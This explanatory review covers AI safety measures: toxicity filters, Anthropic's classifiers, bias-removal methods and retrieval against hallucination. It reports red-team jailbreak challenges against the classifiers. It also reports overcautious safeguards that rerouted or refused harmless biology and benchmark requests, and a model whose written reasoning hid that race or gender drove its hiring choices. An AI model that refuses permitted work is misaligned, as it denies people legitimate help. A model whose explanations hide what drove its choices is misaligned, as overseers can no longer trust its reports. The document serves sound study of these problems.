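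PPLM, another steering method that both 2021 studies tested, adjusts the model's internal state at each step to lower the score from a small toxicity detector. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used a detector in advance to search for standing instructions and settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words, that produced safer and more relevant answers. Harmful answers became less frequent, but the experiment covered only two prompts and one very small model. The team ran a separate search for each prompt and tested the result on that same prompt, so it is unknown whether the settings would help with other prompts. The most influential setting encouraged repetition, and repetitive text may simply have scored well on the two automated measures.

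### What the 2021 experiments found

Two studies changed how researchers think about toxicity scores. In the first, Welbl and colleagues tested three measures on an English language model with 1.4 billion parameters: filtering its training data, choosing the best of up to four drafts, and steering with PPLM. They had each version write 25 continuations of each prompt, using prompts taken from the web. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective API, a widely used detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, rated toxic.

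| Measure | After non-toxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Steering | 25% | 76% |
| Strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Best of up to four drafts | 5% | 31% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

By this test, the problem was nearly solved. The team then asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version, with at least three raters for each one. The raters also found that the measures had made the text less toxic on average, but they disagreed with many of the remaining high scores. After the strongest measures, most of the text that the detector still flagged as likely to be toxic was harmless.

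As in the example of the 10 million conversations, the detector's mistakes make up a growing share of its alarms as real toxicity becomes rare. Many of the mistakes concerned particular groups. Of the high-scoring continuations from the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the score might have removed little more than harmless mentions of gay people.

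The data filters had already caused some damage of this kind. With the strictest filter, the model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for text about the women. It also worsened them more for text about ethnic minorities, especially Hispanic Americans. Predictions for tweets in African American English worsened more than those for tweets in White-aligned English. Raters found the filtered models' sentences about as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered model's, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the problem.

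Choosing between drafts seemed to have little effect on coverage, but Welbl and colleagues warn against trusting that result. Suppose that a filter accepts any given text at least a share ε of the time. The filter can then divide the probability of a text by at most 1/ε, so the model's prediction error on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n

per token. If a filter rejects text about actresses 99% of the time and accepts everything else, ε is 0.01. For a text of 100 tokens, the error then rises by at most 0.046 per token, on top of an error of about 2.4. Actresses could almost disappear from the model's output while the standard measure barely moved.

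Xu and colleagues looked more closely at dialect. They applied four measures to GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text, selection from ten drafts, PPLM, and a steering method called GeDi, which uses a second, smaller language model as the detector. They tested three of these on non-toxic tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. For each version, they measured perplexity. This is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so higher perplexity means worse predictions.

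All three measures made the model's predictions worse, especially for text in African American English or with words such as "gay" and "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on ordinary tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English. The ratio approached 400 as GeDi's strength increased.

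Crowdworkers also compared the four versions' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2, and found all four versions less toxic. But the versions were worse at keeping to the subject and style of the prompt when it was in African American English, so a speaker of that dialect would have had to switch to standard English to get equally good continuations.

Xu and colleagues blame the detectors' training data. Raters who do not know a dialect mistake harmless phrases for abuse, and real abuse often mentions the minorities it targets. The detector therefore learns to associate the dialect and the names of minorities with toxicity, and any method that relies on the detector makes the same error. Better labels would therefore help more than a better steering method.

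### Whether the side effects persist

GPT-2 and the 2021 detectors are long out of date, but newer models show similar bias. In 2025 Joel Mire and colleagues tested reward models, the scoring models used in refusal training, on paired texts in African American and mainstream white English. The reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American texts. They often scored those texts lower than their counterparts, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English. The experiment did not test complete chatbots, so it does not establish how much worse a current product treats speakers of African American English. Stranisci and colleagues' audits of data filters also found that some recent filters treat groups unequally.

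Newer detectors also wrongly flag harmless text on suspicious subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that one of their low-compute detectors caught dangerous answers nearly as well as their best detector, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other detectors did. Scientists face the same problem that speakers of minority dialects faced with earlier detectors, because their ordinary vocabulary resembles the text the detector was trained to stop.

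Average error rates hide this kind of problem. If a detector wrongly blocks 0.5% of requests from a group that makes up 1% of users, and 0.05% of requests from everyone else, the overall rate is only about 0.055%. Developers can find such a group only by measuring its error rate separately.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly documented filters in commercial use guard Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published tests of two generations of these filters, both focused on universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards that work for most questions on a dangerous subject. Someone building a weapon would need many detailed and correct answers, so a jailbreak that works only once would be less useful.

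The first generation consisted of one detector for requests and another for answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary on the company's website, describes a trial in which 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype. They had ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten with a single method. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a more lenient version and tested it automatically:

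| | Without the detectors | With the detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra refusals in real conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing | – | 23.7% |

In 1,000 such attempts, the detectors would cut the number of successes from 860 to 44. The test used 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to defeat safeguards, so 86% is not how often ordinary users get dangerous answers. Refusals rose by 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is not statistically significant, though the true increase may not be zero. At the same rate (0.38%), 10 million conversations would include 38,000 extra refusals.

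A public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test. The detectors withstood five days of attempts, and then four participants obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The participants could check their answers with an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic did not update the detectors during the challenge, as it could have in a real product. Even so, a success rate of 4.4% in an automated test did not mean that the system would withstand a week of determined effort.

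Cunningham and colleagues improved the system in three steps. They first replaced the two detectors with one that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the request. This made the system harder to defeat but increased the computation it needed by half.

The team then added a first detector that read every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to the better detector. It used about a third as much compute as the better detector and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If reading everything with the better detector takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. To save more, the team had to reduce the compute used by the first stage.

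The last step was to replace the first stage with a probe. A probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers the language model has already computed while writing its answer. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In an example with Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate detector. When the probe flags an exchange, the separate detector scores it too, and the system gives their scores almost equal weight. The combination worked better than either alone because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate detectors.

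The table compares the versions, starting with Anthropic's later implementation of the first design. A serious failure means that a method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost compared with the first | Serious failures per million attempts | Real requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate detectors for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
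| One detector that reads both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap detector, then a better one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and detector together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing, which makes the safeguard much easier to keep switched on. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original.

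Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports (from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests). The first design refused only 0.073% of requests when the team rebuilt it for this comparison, and both intermediate versions refused fewer than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system scored requests without acting on them. Out of 10 million requests, the probe would send about 550,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 5,000. Some of those would be dangerous, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the rate of false refusals.

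The evidence that the final version is the hardest to defeat is also thin. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's failure rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation is rough because the attempts were not independent and the team changed the questions and prizes between rounds. The result is consistent with a real improvement but does not prove one. Expert testers outside the prize programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort.

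All of these are output tests. They show that the detectors make dangerous answers much harder to get from Claude, with little downside for most users, but not whether anyone has given up on building a weapon.

### A weaker model as the fallback

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that often sent requests flagged by a detector to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking them. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer, so a low threshold is easier to justify. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and the new safeguards also covered other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

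*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the threshold for biology was so low that almost every question went to the weaker model. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards, and some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic set the threshold this low because Fable 5 could beat experts at some biological tasks and, in the company's own tests, could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

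In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology detector should stop. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now get through far more often, while virology and toxicology remain restricted. The 85% figure does not measure whether the detector now misses dangerous requests more often.

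Replacing one model with another can also mislead people. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. At first, users could not see the safeguards that restricted help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make these safeguards visible. It also warned users to expect more false positives while it refined the detectors.

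A harm detector can act only on the text it checks, and tests of its accuracy don't show whether it is checking all the text it should. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's detectors for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

### Conversations with young people

Most detectors look for overt harms such as threats and slurs. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these detectors also recognise harms that matter especially to young people, such as manipulation or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21 shared 344 of their chatbot conversations. The researchers split these into 3,999 short exchanges, labelled each one, and judged 23% of them risky. To cover rarer risks, they used language models to write thousands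 more exchanges.

The team then tested five existing detectors on 2,921 exchanges, 1,852 of them risky, and trained its own detector, YouthSafe. The table gives each detector's best result. The false positive rates are calculated from Yu and colleagues' published precision and recall.

| Detector | Risky exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 0.7% |
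| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 1% |
| Perspective API | 23% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 44% | 10% |
| Aegis | 66% | 23% |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 21% |

The best existing system, Aegis, missed about a third of risky exchanges when Saha and colleagues gave it their own list of risks, and more than half when it used its original list. They cite the lower figure as evidence that current safeguards give young people limited protection. Aegis also missed a larger share of exchanges about privacy (60%) than of those about self-harm, grooming and mental health (25%).

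Part of the gap reflects a disagreement about what counts as harm. The researchers' list of risks includes a chatbot giving relationship advice. They labelled one exchange as undue influence because a young person hoped to marry someone and the chatbot replied that with enough effort it might happen. A detector built to find hate speech would not flag that reply, and many parents might not object to it either. The OpenAI and Llama Guard results therefore reflect what those detectors were designed to find more than how well they find it.

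YouthSafe had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data as the test, and 73% of the test exchanges were synthetic. Its false alarms are a bigger obstacle to using it. It flagged about a fifth of the harmless exchanges, including a role-play with a horror-film villain. If 1 exchange in 100 were risky, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Blocking every flagged exchange would make a product nearly unusable for teenagers who enjoy dark fiction, so a detector like this is better suited to triggering gentler responses, such as changing the chatbot's tone or offering a link to support.

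Both kinds of training data helped. YouthSafe caught only 67% of the risky exchanges when it was trained without the synthetic data, and its precision fell from 88% to 80% when it was trained without the real data. It classified each exchange without the earlier conversation, so it could not detect dependence or manipulation that builds up over weeks.

### Languages other than English

Both 2021 studies covered only English, and Welbl and colleagues warned against applying their findings to other languages. At the time, Perspective API's toxicity detector supported six languages besides English, out of more than 7,000 in the world.

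Language coverage has since improved. In 2025 Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues released PolyGuard, a detector trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, which outperformed existing open and commercial detectors by 5.5% across several benchmarks. Its training data combined translations of English examples with real conversations in other languages. Sharma and colleagues also used translation to train their detectors. Translation is a cheap way to train a detector to recognize forbidden requests in every language. It works less well for insults and threats, because Hindi or Czech speakers may not use a translated English insult.

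A developer who sets the detector's threshold using mostly English conversations does not know how well it will work in other languages. The same threshold may block many harmless requests in one language and miss most abuse in another. Checking this requires text that competent speakers of each language have labelled, and very little exists for many languages.

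## Reducing stereotypes and unequal treatment

A language model used to detect abuse can treat groups differently by mistaking a dialect for abuse. Models can also link a religion with violence, or rate a job applicant lower because of how they write, without producing a word that a detector would flag. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes representational harm (stereotypes and demeaning descriptions) from allocational harm (an unequal share of jobs, money or services). Most of the research it reviews deals only with stereotypes. One of the few real cases of unequal treatment it cites is a mistranslation that led to an arrest.

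### How the methods work

The simplest method changes the training text. Developers copy sentences that mention a group and swap the group words, for example:

- the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe
- the doctor went to the room and she grabbed the syringe

Counterfactual data augmentation trains a model on both the original text and a copy with the gendered words swapped, so that "doctor" appears equally often with "he" and "she". Researchers have also used it for religion by swapping words such as "church" and "mosque". The method suits English better than French, where changing the gender of one word often means changing others in the sentence.

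Projection changes the model's internal representation of a text instead. As a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called vectors. Researchers give it many pairs of sentences that differ only in words like "he" and "she", and look for the direction u in which the vectors differ. They then remove the part of each vector h that lies along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · u) × u.

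Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If h is (3, 1) and u is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, then h · u is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.8, 0.6) from h leaves (0.6, −0.8). The dot product of this new vector with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the model can no longer get information about gender, or anything useful it also stored there, from that direction.

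A method called Self-Debias also uses the model itself to counteract its bias as it writes. The method first gives the model a prompt that describes the text to follow as discriminating against people because of, for example, their gender. Words that this prompt makes more likely are probably prejudiced, so the method lowers their probability in the ordinary answer. This works like steering with a harm detector, but with the model itself as the detector.

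Finally, developers can fine-tune a model on matched pairs, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, so that it gives both the same score.

### Five methods on the same tests

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019. Three of the methods were word swapping, Self-Debias and SentenceDebias, the projection method described above. The fourth, also a projection method, repeatedly trains a classifier to predict gender from the vector and removes the information the classifier used. The fifth, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network during extra training to try to break up unwanted associations.

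They used three bias tests. SEAT measures whether the model's vectors for female words, for example, lie closer to its vectors for family words than to those for career words. StereoSet has the model choose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to complete a sentence, such as one about a housekeeper's nationality. CrowS-Pairs has it choose between two nearly identical sentences, such as one saying that people who live in trailers are alcoholics and one saying the same of people who live in mansions. On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the score is the share of cases in which the model chooses the stereotype, and 50% is ideal.

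The table shows the results for gender bias in GPT-2, along with its perplexity (lower is better).

| Method | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.7% | 56.9% | 30.2 |
| Swapped words | 64.0% | 56.9% | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.4% | 57.6% | 37.4 |
| Repeated projection | 60.2% | 53.4% | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8% | 56.1% | 31.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1% | 56.1% | 65.5 |

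SentenceDebias achieved the best StereoSet score by a clear margin, but it also more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, and a worse model can get a better bias score. A model that picked its answers at random would score 50%, which is the ideal. If a method damaged GPT-2 so badly that it guessed in half of the cases, its score would fall from 62.7% to about 56.3% without any change in its prejudices. SentenceDebias probably did not do quite that much damage, because GPT-2 still preferred a meaningful completion to a nonsensical one 87% of the time, down from 91%. But the bias score does not show how much of the improvement came from reducing bias.

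Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the best method. It lowered both scores for gender, race and religion in BERT and GPT-2, while the other methods were less consistent, especially for race and religion. It reduced GPT-2's fluency only slightly, although BERT's equivalent of perplexity rose by 23%. Self-Debias changes only the text a model writes, not its vectors, so the team could not run SEAT on it, and it does not help a model fine-tuned to sort documents.

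The survey is stronger evidence than a catalogue of methods because the team ran every method itself, on the same models and tests, and measured both bias and loss of ability. Readers can therefore rank the methods, which they could not do from the 2023 survey of technical measures. In these tests, swapping words, a technique designed mainly for gender bias, raised GPT-2's gender score on StereoSet.

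The bias tests used by Meade and colleagues are a weak point of their study. SEAT detected no significant gender bias in the original GPT-2, although StereoSet did. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, so its religion score has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. Meade and colleagues warn that these tests can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased. They also did not study effects on people, and the models they tested are long obsolete.

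### Prejudice that training on human ratings missed

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human ratings removes prejudice that a model never states openly. They adapted a linguistics technique in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They gave models tweets in African American English and standard American English, some in pairs with the same meaning (such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real"), and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

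When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words like "brilliant" and "ambitious", but it associated writers of African American English with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the 12 models tested, the stereotypes that appeared in response to the dialect were more negative than any about African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs.

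An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports on hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of the others. These figures show that the models are prejudiced, but they do not predict real conviction rates because no court decides cases this way.

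The study compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human ratings, with GPT-3.5, which was, to isolate the effect of that training. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the associations with African Americans as a named group rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The associations with African American English moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison covers only two models, which may have differed in other ways. But the result is plausible, because raters notice an insult and are unlikely to notice that a model trusts one writer less than another. Reward models, as mentioned earlier, also tend to score African American English lower.

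Prejudice against African American English has persisted in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yes-or-no questions about short texts. When asked whether the writer of a self-introduction was hireable, every model answered "yes" less often if the text was in African American English, by 30 percentage points on average. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Törnberg used only 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg also added the dialect features systematically, which may have enlarged the effect, since Hofmann and colleagues had found that texts with more of these features evoke stronger stereotypes.

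Names had the opposite effect on hiring ratings. In otherwise identical texts, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. Yet 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias that auditors most often look for, while leaving the underlying stereotypes in place. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did not examine how the models were trained.

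Other recent work qualifies the 2024 finding that models behave well when a group is named. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) had ten models recommend things such as jobs and homes to two writers, one of whom used a dialect such as Bavarian. On questions about education, GPT-5 Mini had a bias score of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning it made the stereotyped choice about 95% of the time. For example, it sent the dialect writer to the stall for farmworkers and the other writer to the stall for psychiatrists. Telling the models outright that someone wrote in dialect usually made the bias worse. Standard German with random errors produced less bias than dialect on nearly every trait, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the results.

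Models can also respond differently when users mention their group. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open-weight models refused more requests when the user stated that he was Black. When the instruction was in African American English instead, the models almost never refused, but their answers on sensitive subjects were more negative. The dialect cue was a single slangy sentence that the researchers drafted with a language model's help, so real speakers may get different results.

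Fine-tuning on matched pairs has so far reduced some biases and worsened others. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate dialect tweets and their standard versions on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings grew when a model was shown both versions together, which is closer to how an employer ranks candidates. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. This shrank the gap for half of the traits and widened it for others when the model rated tweets one at a time, but shrank it for only four traits and widened it for eight when the model compared them side by side. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved in the one-at-a-time test, so the overall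 pattern is more reliable than the result for any single trait. Instructions to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but their effect varied with the wording and from one run to the next.

### Decisions about jobs and aid

Studies of hiring have reached opposite conclusions about which groups models favour, sometimes for the same model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test called JobFair in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. Other studies found bias against women. In a 2024 study by Huy Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 favoured candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but proposed lower salaries for women when considering candidates one at a time.

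*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) shows that the format of a test can produce contradictory results. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, in which names signalled the claimants' race and gender. The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants when they rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, but put Asian claimants slightly behind white ones when they ranked requests side by side.

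The models also had to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, most models gave everyone the same amount essentially every time. When the requests also described different situations, which made the purpose of the test less obvious, the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102. Part of the increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, which keeps random differences from cancelling out. Still, an auditor who used only the obvious version would have reported almost no bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so the choice of test has practical consequences there.

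The stated cause of someone's need had a much larger effect than their name. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than those who had caused it by an ordinary choice, such as quitting a job. That second group got $691 more than people whose trouble came from something like heavy drinking. Human donors and voters make similar distinctions, but Lukk doubts that models should do the same. None of the methods in this section addresses that kind of unequal treatment, because people disagree about whether it is unfair.

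One measure has changed decisions in a fairly realistic test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés, varied the names, and asked which candidates to interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a bare test, this instruction was enough to keep the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

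The models' explanations did not reveal this. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the race or gender signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a manager reading it would have found nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks then used a gentler form of projection, which sets the part of a vector along the race or gender direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages instead of removing it. In the earlier example, if the midpoint is 1, the vector (3, 1) becomes (1.4, −0.2) instead of (0.6, −0.8). Removing that part entirely had left some models unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint, the gaps in four open-weight models were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1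 to 3.7 points, a small loss for most of the models but not all.

This result is better evidence than a lower stereotype score because the measure changed who got an interview, though only in a simulation without real applicants or detailed job descriptions. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer using a closed model cannot apply it without the developer's help. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and white, male and female candidates, and did not test whether the method removes prejudice against a dialect.

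### Whether general bias tests predict decisions

Developers would save a lot of work if a good score on a general bias test like StereoSet meant that a model made fair decisions, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews the evidence. Early studies found that reducing bias in a model's vectors often had little effect on bias in the tasks people used the model for. Some later studies of fine-tuned models also found only weak links between the two kinds of bias, while others found stronger links when users steered a model with prompts or had it write summaries. The early studies used much simpler models, so they are a poor guide to current chatbots.

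Bias tests can fail to predict unequal outcomes partly because many of them compare averages, while an employer or lender picks from the top of a list. Suppose a model scores three loan applicants from each of two groups. Group A gets 9, 9 and 0, and group B gets 6, 6 and 6. Both groups average 6, so a comparison of averages shows no bias, but if the bank has only two loans to give, both go to group A. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024) tested ten models on two selection tasks and found that common bias measures were unreliable guides to the actual gaps in outcomes. A measure called rank-biserial correlation did much better. It compares each applicant in one group with each applicant in the other, then subtracts the share of pairs in which B's applicant scores higher from the share in which A's does. In the example, A's applicant scores higher in six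 of the nine pairs and B's in three, which gives 0.33 and shows that group A has an advantage.

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, however, argued in 2025 that the right kind of general test does predict decisions. Models such as GPT-4 that looked fair on standard benchmarks still had strong hidden associations, and tests that made a model compare two groups predicted its decisions better than tests that judged one group at a time. The German experiment partly supports this argument. Models that associated dialect speakers with low education also steered them towards jobs that require little education. But the models tended to associate dialect speakers with unfriendly words, and then treated them as the friendlier people when making decisions.

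Törnberg found a similar reversal. The models rated people with Black names low on self-discipline, yet rated them as more hireable. With dialect, the hiring judgements matched the stereotypes. A bad score on a stereotype test is therefore a reason to examine a model's decisions, but no score can replace an audit of them. The audit has to use the employer's actual instructions, because in Karvonen and Marks's experiment a company description alone raised one model's racial gap from 2 to 11 percentage points.

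## Grounding answers in sources to reduce factual errors

Reducing bias in a language model doesn't stop it from inventing a court ruling or a drug dose. Researchers call such fluent, confident falsehoods hallucinations. Developers try to prevent them mainly by giving the model documents to work from and by training it to indicate when it lacks the information to answer.

### Why models state falsehoods fluently

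A language model learns the form of a fact much more easily than the fact itself. It can learn from thousands of biographies that a date follows "was born on", but a particular person's birthday may appear on one page or none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

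A later version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proves that a model fresh from pretraining must make such errors even if its training data contain none. Imagine an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones. One can use the model to sort them, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this sorts a share m of the statements wrongly, the share of errors in the model's own writing is at least

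2m − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, which is normally small after pretraining. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so V/E is about 0.005. If the model missorts 10% of birthday statements and δ is negligible, at least 19% of those it writes will be wrong.

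A model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once helps estimate how many were never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

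This doesn't explain invented references, because the titles of books and papers usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which is a good reason to let the model look things up.

Later training corrects many errors but can encourage others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident answers, so a reward model may score a plausible made-up answer above "I don't know".

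Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, partly because they define it differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions are unanswerable, but argues that a model can abstain. Both claims can be true, because a model that doesn't know an answer can decline to give one.

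### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval means searching the web or another collection of documents and putting the results into the model's prompt. Suppose a tenant in Scotland asks a chatbot whether her landlord can raise the rent twice in a year.

1. Query: the model turns her question into search terms. If it leaves out "Scotland", all the later steps may work on English law. It may also skip the search and answer from memory.
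2. Search: a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The right page may be missing, or may rank below one from before the law changed.
3. Selection: whole pages would fill the prompt, so the software cuts them into passages and keeps those that best match the question. It may keep the general rule and drop the exception two paragraphs later.
4. Answer: the model writes a reply from the passages. It can misread them, or fill a gap from memory without marking the join.
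5. Citation: the model attaches a source to each claim. The source may not exist, or may exist and not support the claim.
6. Check: a person or another model opens the source and compares. A checker who reads only the search engine's short extract can pass a false claim or reject a true one.

In the selection step, the software usually turns the question and each passage into vectors, q and d, and ranks the passages by

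(q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A passage with a high score is about the same subject as the question but may not answer it. A passage on rent increases in England may score almost as high as one on Scotland.

Small failure rates add up. If each of the first five steps goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 77% of the time. A check that catches half of the failures still leaves 11% of answers wrong.

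### Error rates with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured where models go wrong when told to cite sources. The researchers wrote 950 difficult opening questions, and a language model added two follow-up questions to each. An automated judge looked up a sample of the claims, reading full documents where it could. A claim counted as an error if the judge couldn't find its source or the source didn't support it. For coding questions, a whole response counted as an error if it contained an invented package, import or function. The table shows the error rates of two leading models from late 2025, with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode.

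| | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

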